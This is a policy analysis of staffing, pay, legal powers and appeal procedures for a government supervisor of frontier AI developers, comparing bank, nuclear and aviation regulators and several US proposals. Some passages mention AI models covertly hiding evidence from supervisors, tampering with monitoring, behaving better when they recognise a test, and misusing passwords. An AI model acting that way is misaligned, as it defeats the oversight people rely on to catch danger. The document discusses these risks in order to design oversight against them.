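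The institute can achieve a lot with few people when it tests a finished product. Its red team, which simulates attacks, needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But unlike a bank supervisor, the institute depends on the companies' agreement. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in June a government spokesperson told the House of Lords that the institute gets early access because developers respect it. Later in the year the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

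The institute has also had to cope with a government reorganisation. In July Computer Weekly reported that Burnham was disbanding DSIT and moving its work to a new department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes 12 months, and that developers could produce three generations of models in that time.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and tests models before release under agreements with developers. Mint puts its budget at $10 million a year. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies a budget of about $100 million, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which analyzes a plan that OpenAI published in June. At the PRA's average cost per post, and $1.30 to the pound, $10 million would pay for about 30 people and $100 million for about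 300.

OpenAI's plan would require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Suppose CAISI has one qualified team that takes 30 days to test a model, and the deadline is 45 days. If two developers submit models in the same week, the second may release its model when the team is halfway through testing it. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests either funding CAISI to keep pace with releases or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

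The European Commission's AI Office has a firmer legal position than either, because the EU's AI Act lets it demand information from developers and evaluate their models. It still needs staff who know what to ask for.

### Published estimates

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They use "audit" broadly, to include evaluations, inspections and monitoring.

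They reached this figure partly by comparing industries. For each one, they divided the number of officials who do this kind of work by the industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for American advanced AI revenue at the time. Aviation had about 1,822 such officials and $63 billion of revenue, or 29 officials per billion dollars, which implies about 720 for AI. Medical devices had 1,207 officials but $185 billion of revenue, which implies only about 160. The highest result, about 1,700, came from nuclear cybersecurity, which had 36 officials.

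Revenue is a weak measure of how much there is to supervise. If five developers doubled their sales without training any more models, the formula would double the number of officials. The nuclear result is especially fragile because it divides by roughly half a billion dollars of cybersecurity sales rather than the much larger value of the electricity. The paper calls these figures rough and simplistic.

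It also estimates the work that one new model, or one major update, would require. Most of that work would go into four kinds of test: experts trying to draw out dangerous knowledge, tests of what the model can do or tends to do by itself, studies of how people use it, and assessments of its effects on society. If the risks proved serious, Stein and colleagues thought each kind might soon need 10 to 100 people for a month. The four together would then take 40 to 400 person-months per model. If five developers each produced two such models a year, testing them would occupy 33 to 333 people full time.

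These figures span a tenfold range, which is too wide to set a budget. They also date from early 2024 and mainly cover testing models, whereas a supervisor would have to read internal records and question managers too. Hundreds of officials is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude, but nobody has measured how much each additional official would improve safety.

The number also depends on how much work the government gives to private companies. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies run the most sensitive tests and let private auditors, under public oversight, check things like a developer's governance. Khan is more doubtful about private assessors. She argues that they make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers and hardly any qualified private assessors. Government staff might be quicker to organise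 and easier to keep independent.

### An illustrative calculation

The following estimate is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes five developers, each with a dedicated team, and covers three possible team sizes.

A team of 10 could follow the main training runs, read incident reports and meet managers regularly, but it might have only one or two people who understood the developer's security or its monitoring. If one of them left, the team could lose most of what it knew about that subject. A team of 20 would have some backup in each subject, and a team of 40 would be slightly larger than the OCC's average team for a big banking group.

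Dedicated teams would need help from specialists who test one risk across all five developers. Stein and colleagues suggest that gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If the agency assigned 12 people to each of five subjects, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, the security of model weights and the automation of AI research, it would need 60 specialists.

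The calculation then adds one person in legal, security or support work for every four supervisors and specialists. An agency supervising frontier AI would not need many lawyers. At the NRC, the FAA, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, lawyers make up less than 15% of the combined number of lawyers and staff who monitor firms, according to a count that Stein and colleagues reproduce. The agency would need more security staff than most, because it would hold several developers' secrets.

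The last item is training and rotation. If people stay for five years and spend the first year learning, a fifth of the staff are still learning at any time. The agency must employ 125 people to have 100 who are fully trained.

| | Teams of 10 | Teams of 20 | Teams of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated teams, five developers | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Shared specialists | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Legal, security and support | 27.5 | 40 | 65 |
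| Training and rotation | 27.5 | 40 | 65 |
| **Total posts** | **165** | **240** | **390** |
| Yearly cost at public-sector pay | £41m | £60m | £98m |
| Yearly cost at industry pay | £96m | £140m | £228m |

The public-sector row uses the PRA's average of £250,000 per post. The industry row adds £400,000 for each supervisor, specialist and trainee, but nothing for legal and support staff. This premium is an assumption. It would raise a technical employee's pay from about £105,000, the middle of the range the AI Security Institute advertises, to about £500,000. Developers pay partly in shares, so the true gap between public-sector and industry pay varies widely by person and by year.

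Team size has the largest effect on the number of posts. Increasing it from 10 to 40 adds 225 posts. With teams of 20, doubling the number of developers adds 150 posts and doubling the number of shared specialists adds 90. If people stayed for three years instead of five, the agency would need 40 more posts.

Pay affects the cost more than team size does. Paying industry rates to teams of 20 adds £80 million a year, while moving from the smallest teams to the largest at public-sector pay adds £56 million. Pay would still have the larger effect if the premium were anything above about £280,000 per person. On these assumptions, a government could hire teams of 10 at industry rates or teams of 40 at public rates for almost the same money. The smaller, better-paid teams might be better at recognising a dangerous training method, but they would have less time to look for one.

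These cost estimates may all be too low, because they leave out most of the computing power an AI supervisor would need. The AI Security Institute's budget works out at up to £660,000 per technical employee, far more than their pay. Khan expects computing to be a smaller problem than salaries, since testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. But she says secure facilities for classified work would be expensive.

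The totals agree with Stein and colleagues' "hundreds", but this is weak confirmation because the calculation uses their figure for the specialists. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor has access to all five developers. A British agency could not count on sending 20 people to a company whose laboratories are in California.

### Finding people and keeping them

New NRC inspectors study reactor technology, train on simulators and accompany qualified colleagues before they face an oral examination board. Learning the plant they are assigned to can then take another year or two. The NRC can train people this way because reactors change slowly and much of the knowledge is already in manuals.

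An AI supervisor could not rely on such a course. Much of what its staff would need to know is known only inside the developers, and Khan argues that a credible evaluator must hire people who have worked there. Without such staff, it would have to let the companies decide how to measure danger. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would write the methods, but it would work with the developers and use measurements they supply. Khan would accept the developers' contributions as long as the agency publishes its methods, has outsiders check them and makes the final decisions itself.

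But former employees of AI developers would not be enough. They may know how to inspect a training run without knowing how to question a board or document a finding that will survive an appeal. The British supervisors of the Co-operative Bank had the opposite problem, since they knew how to supervise but had too little specialist help with its property loans. Members of a mixed team could learn both skills from each other if they stayed long enough.

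Pay makes recruitment difficult. Most of the AI Security Institute's offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to Jobs Radar, which republishes its advertisements. This includes a technical allowance on top of the basic salary, which helps the institute pay scarce experts more. Stein and colleagues found average salaries of $150,000 and $182,000 for deep-learning engineers on two job sites in 2024, so the institute's best offers can compete for an ordinary AI engineer, but they cannot match what a frontier developer will pay someone who has trained its largest models.

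OpenAI proposes that CAISI copy the special hiring powers of CHIPS for America, the US programme that subsidises computer-chip factories. Khan replies that those powers make hiring faster but do not close the pay gap.

Some people will accept less money for work they think is important. The Star describes a member of the institute's red team, a Harvard graduate, who turned down a technology job in San Francisco to work there. The institute's chief technology officer previously led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These hires are good evidence that a public body can recruit excellent people, but finding 200 of them and persuading them to stay would be harder.

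A modest pay rise might recover part of its cost by keeping staff longer. In the calculation with teams of 20, the agency needs 40 more posts if people leave after three years instead of five, which costs £10 million a year. The same money would give each of its 200 technical employees another £50,000 a year. If the rise kept them for the full five years, the agency would have more experienced staff at no extra cost. It is unknown whether £50,000 would be enough to keep them that long, but an agency could test this by offering the rise to one group first.

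A supervisor can also fill the gap through secondment, in which another employer lends it someone for a fixed period. The Prudential Regulation Authority increased its use of secondments in 2025/26 to develop its staff's skills. An AI supervisor could borrow security experts from intelligence agencies, or researchers from universities, without persuading them to give up their careers. OpenAI's plan also suggests temporary government postings for experienced AI researchers.

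An employee lent to the agency but still paid by a developer would be in much the same position as a Boeing unit member. The agency could pay the salary and keep the person away from work on that developer. But with only five developers, someone who had worked at two could help supervise just three. Cooling-off rules would similarly limit which developers the person could work for after the tour.

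### Using the developers' own tools

AI could let a small team examine far more material. If a person needed five minutes to read each of the 141,000 test runs that Anthropic searched for real intrusions, the job would take 11,750 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. An AI tool that picked out the most suspicious 1% would leave about 1,400 runs, which one person could read in three weeks. This would help only if the tool's selection included the runs that matter.

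The PRA is already betting cautiously on automation. It plans to cut about 140 posts in 2026/27 and use the savings to help pay for new technology, including tools that automate parts of supervision. Its governing committee judged that the PRA had adequate resources in 2025/26, after an earlier cut of 55 posts, but expected the Bank of England's wider technology programme to slow some of the PRA's own projects. The PRA is losing staff while its new supervisory system is still moving from design to delivery.

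A further problem for an AI supervisor is that the best tools come from the companies it would supervise. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, is getting £100 million from the government, while OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This arrangement may suit a laboratory that looks for biological threats, but a supervisor that accepted similar credits would depend for much of its capacity on companies that could decline to renew them.

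A developer that hosted the supervisor's tool might also be able to see what the supervisor was investigating. If the tool was built on the model the supervisor was checking, it might miss the same problems. In the worst case, a model that was covertly working against its developers could hide the evidence from the supervisor too.

The agency could reduce these risks by paying for the tools under a long contract and running them on government computers. It could check one developer's records with a rival's model, or with one whose weights anyone can download, and have people read a random sample of the records the tool had dismissed. It could also hide 50 known incidents among the records. If the tool found 45 of them, the agency could estimate that it misses about a tenth of incidents of known kinds, though it might miss far more of any kind that nobody had seen before.

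## What powers and legal protection a supervisor of frontier AI would need

A supervisor with several hundred skilled staff would still need legal powers. Without them, it could enter a developer's offices only by invitation, as the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI do now, and it could not make the company fix what it found.

### What the law already provides

The European Union gives its officials the most discretion. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict,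 withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are weaker over models that a developer uses only for its own work, because the Act mainly covers models it puts on the European market. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

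American state laws rely on reports and audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which IAPP's *A View from DC* calls the law's main distinguishing feature. The policy writer Anton Leicht reports that California has since joined the few states that use licensed private verifiers. A licence gives verifiers official standing but does not by itself let state officials order a developer to change anything.

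No law in the United States requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). A developer could therefore publish a weak plan, follow it and pass its audit. One reason, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, is that the more ambitious state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

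The federal government has no such statute, but on 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* cites the directive as an example of opaque, ad hoc governance. So officials already exercise some discretion, but no AI statute sets out what they may object to or how developers can appeal.

### Four American proposals

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) comes closest to bank supervision. It would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. One federal team would continuously examine each company's safety practices, as Federal Reserve teams do at the largest banks, and could discover that the company had skipped a test. A separate federal team would test the models and could discover that one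 is more dangerous than the company thought. In ARI's fictional account of a year under this plan, 10 to 12 examiners are based inside a company, and testers from a national laboratory look for the same danger at every developer.

Leicht would instead send in private evaluators such as METR, with the government's backing but no binding powers. They would investigate incidents, watch safety practices and alert officials to danger. He argues that the government lacks the expertise to do this itself, that agencies are still fighting over who controls AI policy, and that a developer's staff would not speak freely around officials. He would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time, so his plan could begin with a phone call from the White House.

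Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Under the draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would license private verifiers to audit large developers and judge their safety plans (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Section-by-Section Summary*). The sponsors later divided the draft. Eleven bills carrying most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). On 17 September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

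The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would move the licensing of verifiers to a new under secretary of commerce. Each large developer would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether the plan is good enough.

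In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outsiders would test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Khan contrasts this with OpenAI's plan, which would give CAISI no such power.

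| | ARI | Leicht | FRONTIER Act | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines or tests | Federal examiners and testers, perhaps with private verifiers later | Private evaluators | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | A government agency or authorised private evaluators |
| Who judges whether safeguards are good enough | The government | The government, advised by evaluators | Licensed verifiers, within federal minimum requirements | The government, after the tests |
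| Use inside the company | Counts as deployment | Evaluators watch it | The safety plan must address it, but it does not count as deployment | Not singled out; the power concerns deployment |
| Form | Blueprint | Essay | Bill | Essay, with a legislative proposal from Anthropic |

### Public officials or private assessors

Officials at the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) judge banks themselves but can commission section 166 reports from private experts. ARI proposes a similar division for frontier AI. Private verifiers might eventually check whether a developer follows its safety plan, but the government would always decide whether the plan is adequate.

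For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would give much of that second judgment to a private verifier, which would have to consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is partly a political question, because the people exposed to the risk may not be the ones who benefit. A company hired by the developer is poorly placed to answer it.

The bill does give verifiers a reason to be strict, because a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a repair that the developer failed to make. But this exception could encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault. Silicon Valley Bank's long list of open findings did not help anyone see which problem mattered most.

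The proposals also differ on how far verifiers should be liable for their mistakes. The Great American AI Act draft would make verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners check the same things, then reduce it as private examination becomes the main safeguard. ARI's rule is better, because a verifier that faces no liability and wants to please its client has little reason to report problems.

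Leicht's best argument is that his plan could start quickly, because METR and a few similar groups already have the skills. A supervisor could also hire these groups itself, as the PRA hires outside experts. Leicht also expects evaluators to become tougher once the government guarantees their access. This is plausible because they would no longer need the developer's goodwill, though under his plan they would need the goodwill of the White House.

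If private verification matures, ARI would have the developer choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government assign another. A review would follow if the two verifiers reached markedly different conclusions. Research on American banks that alternate between state and federal examiners gives this arrangement some support.

### Information rights during training and internal use

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors can enter a plant at any hour without suspecting a fault. A supervisor of frontier AI would need equivalent access to developers, starting during training. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. Any duty tied to deployment would therefore start too late to cover an incident during training or testing, such as OpenAI's in 2026.

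ARI counts internal use as deployment, so in its fictional year the company gives 45 days' notice before its own staff use a new model. Federal testers do not evaluate training runs, but resident examiners see internal test results and know about the model months earlier. The company also reports every quarter how much of its research is done by AI and how much of that work a person reviews. The examiners make their own estimates, and a large gap between their figures and the company's would suggest that at least one set is wrong.

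How much access the law should grant depends on what the supervisor needs to detect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much outsiders can rely on an audit.

| Level | Typical access | What auditors may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of querying one system, with limited internal information | Differences between written policy and what staff do |
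| 2 | Months of work with partial access to models, internal records and staff | Problems they did not sample, or sustained concealment |
| 3 | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous access, with tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. They considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible in January 2026, because some of the technology and organisation did not yet exist.

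A supervisor should nevertheless have the legal authority that level 3 describes. Auditors at level 2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical. Neither assumption would have been safe at Boeing, where the most revealing test result stayed in internal documents. A law can already grant the right to examine anything, and the supervisor can use that right more fully as monitoring improves.

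### A ladder of responses

The PRA's five stages and the NRC's colours let officials respond to a small problem without treating it as an emergency. A supervisor of frontier AI could use a similar graded scale.

| Trigger | Response | Who decides | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something looks unusual | Demand records, interview staff | Examiner | NRC residents' daily inspections |
| A specific weakness | Written finding with a repair date | Head of the examination team | The PRA's letter to a bank's board |
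| A missed repair date or serious weakness | Limit the model's users, tools or permissions | Senior official, after a review by staff from outside the team | The PRA's power to restrict a bank's activities |
| The developer cannot support a claim on which safety depends | Pause the training run or release | The agency's governing board | An NRC shutdown order |
| Severe harm is happening or imminent | Immediate halt or recall | A senior official named in law, followed by a court | The FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX |

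The intermediate steps matter because officials hesitate to use a drastic power. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the bill to give the government more ways to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The fourth step requires less proof than the fifth. If an AI supervisor had to prove a model was dangerous before it could pause the work and investigate, it would face the same problem as the NRC at Davis-Besse, where only a shutdown could produce the proof. The supervisor should be able to order a pause if the developer cannot show, for example, that its monitoring would detect an agent stealing a password.

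ARI goes further and proposes that if a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment would stop until they settle the dispute. This gives the developer a strong reason to produce evidence quickly. But it could also let one stubborn examiner stop a project by disagreeing, which is why only the governing board can order a pause under the ladder.

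A pause in training is less drastic than it sounds, because the developer can usually resume the run from a saved checkpoint. It loses time and pays for idle computers, but it doesn't lose the whole run. The power to reverse a release, which Amodei proposes, would do little once people have downloaded a model's weights, because those copies cannot be recalled. The supervisor would have to decide before the weights are published.

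Fines can support these orders but not replace them. The Great American AI Act draft would cap fines at $1 million a day, about 0.7% of daily revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year. Fines at that rate would take more than four years to reach the EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover, which is $1.5 billion for this developer.

### Deadlines for acting on a known problem

In ARI's fictional year, the testers have 30 of the 45 days before internal use is due to begin. They find that the model is better at hacking than the company's own tests showed. The company receives a findings letter and has seven days to reply, which would leave up to eight days for a decision within the original timetable. The company does not use the model internally while it makes repairs, because its own safety plan requires it to wait.

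If the testers find nothing within 30 days, the company may proceed, unless the testers give a written reason for needing more time. This rule is sensible for a routine test because it prevents an agency from delaying a model by leaving it in a queue. When officials already know about a serious problem, the restriction should instead stay until a named official accepts the repair.

Every serious finding should also have a date on which that official must decide. The official could accept the repair, extend the deadline or escalate to the next enforcement step, and must record the reasons that day. At Davis-Besse, the NRC recorded its reasons a year late. Minor findings, such as missing paperwork, should be exempt, because officials would otherwise spend their time extending deadlines for them.

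### Secure tenure and funding

The president dismissed an NRC commissioner in 2025 despite the commissioner's fixed term, and neither congressional text appears to give an AI supervisor even a fixed term. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act and CAISI's director in the earlier draft, and whoever appoints an official can usually dismiss them.

A law could give an AI supervisor's board fixed terms and require the president to explain any dismissal to Congress in writing. It could also require the staff's recommendation to be permanently recorded before the board votes. A president might still succeed in replacing the board, but the new members would have to overrule the staff openly. ARI proposes rotating examiners regularly and limiting their moves between the agency and the companies.

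Secure funding matters for similar reasons. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees, but Congress would still have to vote to provide the $100 million. Developers should be no more able than the firms that pay the PRA and the NRC to withhold fees or switch to a friendlier regulator.

Private verifiers need more protection because they can lose a client. ARI would pass their fees through a government-run fund and cap the share of its income a verifier could earn from any one developer. It would also end the regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date would force a review, but also give developers a date by which to lobby for weaker rules.

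### Publication

The PRA keeps most findings secret, partly to avoid destabilising banks, while the NRC publishes its inspectors' reports. An AI developer has no depositors who could start a run, so the NRC is the better precedent for AI supervision.

ARI's fictional year involves more secrecy than necessary. The public can read the company's safety plan and a combined report on research automation across the industry, but never learns about the dispute over hacking. A supervisor could publish such a finding once the developer has fixed the weakness, or on a set date if the fix takes longer. Technical details that would help an attacker could stay confidential for longer.

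Someone other than the developer must settle disputes over redactions. Khan recommends filing the full version with a regulator, so that officials can check what the public version leaves out. Under that arrangement, officials could have compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report as a matter of routine.

### Appeals to a court or tribunal

When the Upper Tribunal finds a PRA supervisory decision flawed, it sends the decision back to the PRA instead of substituting its own. The same approach would suit most disputes about AI, because judges are unlikely to know whether a monitoring system is good enough, but they can judge whether officials had evidence, followed the law and treated competitors alike. This kind of review would provide some of the protection Amodei wants against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

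An emergency order needs a faster procedure. Under ARI's plan, it would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

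That standard is right for an order that officials issue before the developer can object. If it also applied to the lower steps of the ladder, a supervisor could not require ordinary repairs until the danger was nearly out of control. A tribunal reviewing those steps should ask only whether the finding was reasonable, and it should decide within weeks so that a ruling in the developer's favor still comes in time to help.

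### What a developer may certify itself

Even a large agency would have to leave many checks to the developer. After the failures over MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, Congress made the FAA review critical new features before delegating findings on them. A similar rule for AI could let a developer certify a check only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The supervisor has already studied the method and agreed on what it measures.
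- Another person could repeat the check from stored records and get the same answer.
- The developer could detect and reverse an error before it caused serious harm.
- The employees who certify the result do not answer to the managers responsible for the launch, and can speak to the supervisor without telling anyone.
- The supervisor repeats a sample of the checks without warning.

A developer could then certify that it had run the agreed tests with the agreed settings, or that only authorised staff had access to a model, but not that the tests were sufficient or that the remaining risk was acceptable.

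Approval must also end when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model, such as a new tool or a weaker filter, that can make an earlier audit misleading. They propose that the most thorough certifications should lapse automatically after a material change. A decision should return to the supervisor when any of the following happens:

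- The model gains access to more people, tools, networks or passwords.
- People review less of its work, or the developer weakens its monitoring.
- Further training could have altered the behaviour that the supervisor tested.
- New evidence contradicts an assumption behind the approval.

The developer should not have the final say on whether a change is important. Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an existing system, which helped it avoid closer scrutiny. The FRONTIER Act would have federal officials write criteria for a "substantial modification", but each developer would initially decide whether a change met them.

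The supervisor could instead require a list of all changes and inspect a sample of those the developer called minor. If it inspected a random tenth, it would have a 10% chance of catching a single misclassified change, but about a 65% chance of catching at least one if there were ten. Examiners could improve these odds by choosing changes that affect permissions or monitoring.

### A model that receives wider permissions

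Suppose a supervisor allows 200 of a developer's engineers to use a new model. The model writes code in a closed environment without internet access, and an engineer reads every change before it enters the company's systems. If the model proposes 500 changes a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful change appears about every 20 days, and the engineer reviewing it has a chance to stop it.

Two months later, managers want the model to work overnight with access to the internet and the computers that train other models. It would make 20,000 changes a day, and engineers would read 2% of them. At the same error rate, it would make two harmful changes a day, and engineers would leave 98% of harmful changes unread. The error rate might also rise, because the model would have passwords it could misuse.

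A rule that applied only to new models would not cover this change, because the model's weights are the same. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification probably would not cover it either, because it refers to a change in how a developer deploys a model, and internal use is not deployment. ARI's plan would require the developer to report a material change in research automation within four business days of discovering it. By that deadline the model could have made 80,000 changes, though resident examiners might have heard about the developer's plan beforehand.

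Under the criteria above, the developer would have to ask the supervisor before making this change, because it gives the model more access and removes most of the human review. The examiners would ask who reads the overnight alerts and how quickly that person can cut the model off. The testing team would give the model its new permissions in a copy of the company's network containing fake passwords it is not allowed to use.

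Suppose a model never misuses a password in 400 test runs. A model that misuses a password in 0.75% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of that result, and at 1,000 runs a night it would misuse a password seven or eight times a night. The tested model might also have behaved better because it recognised the test.

The supervisor could therefore approve overnight work in the closed environment but withhold the passwords and internet access. It could require the developer to show that its monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 planted attempts at misuse and cuts off access within a minute. The developer could certify that its access lists were correct and its logs complete, but the supervisor would judge whether the monitoring was adequate.

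If the developer appealed, the old permissions would stay in force until the tribunal decided. Its engineers could keep using the model as before, so the delay would slow the project somewhat but not stop it. If the developer later passed the monitoring test, the supervisor could grant the wider access to 50 engineers first and examine a month of real logs before extending it to the rest.
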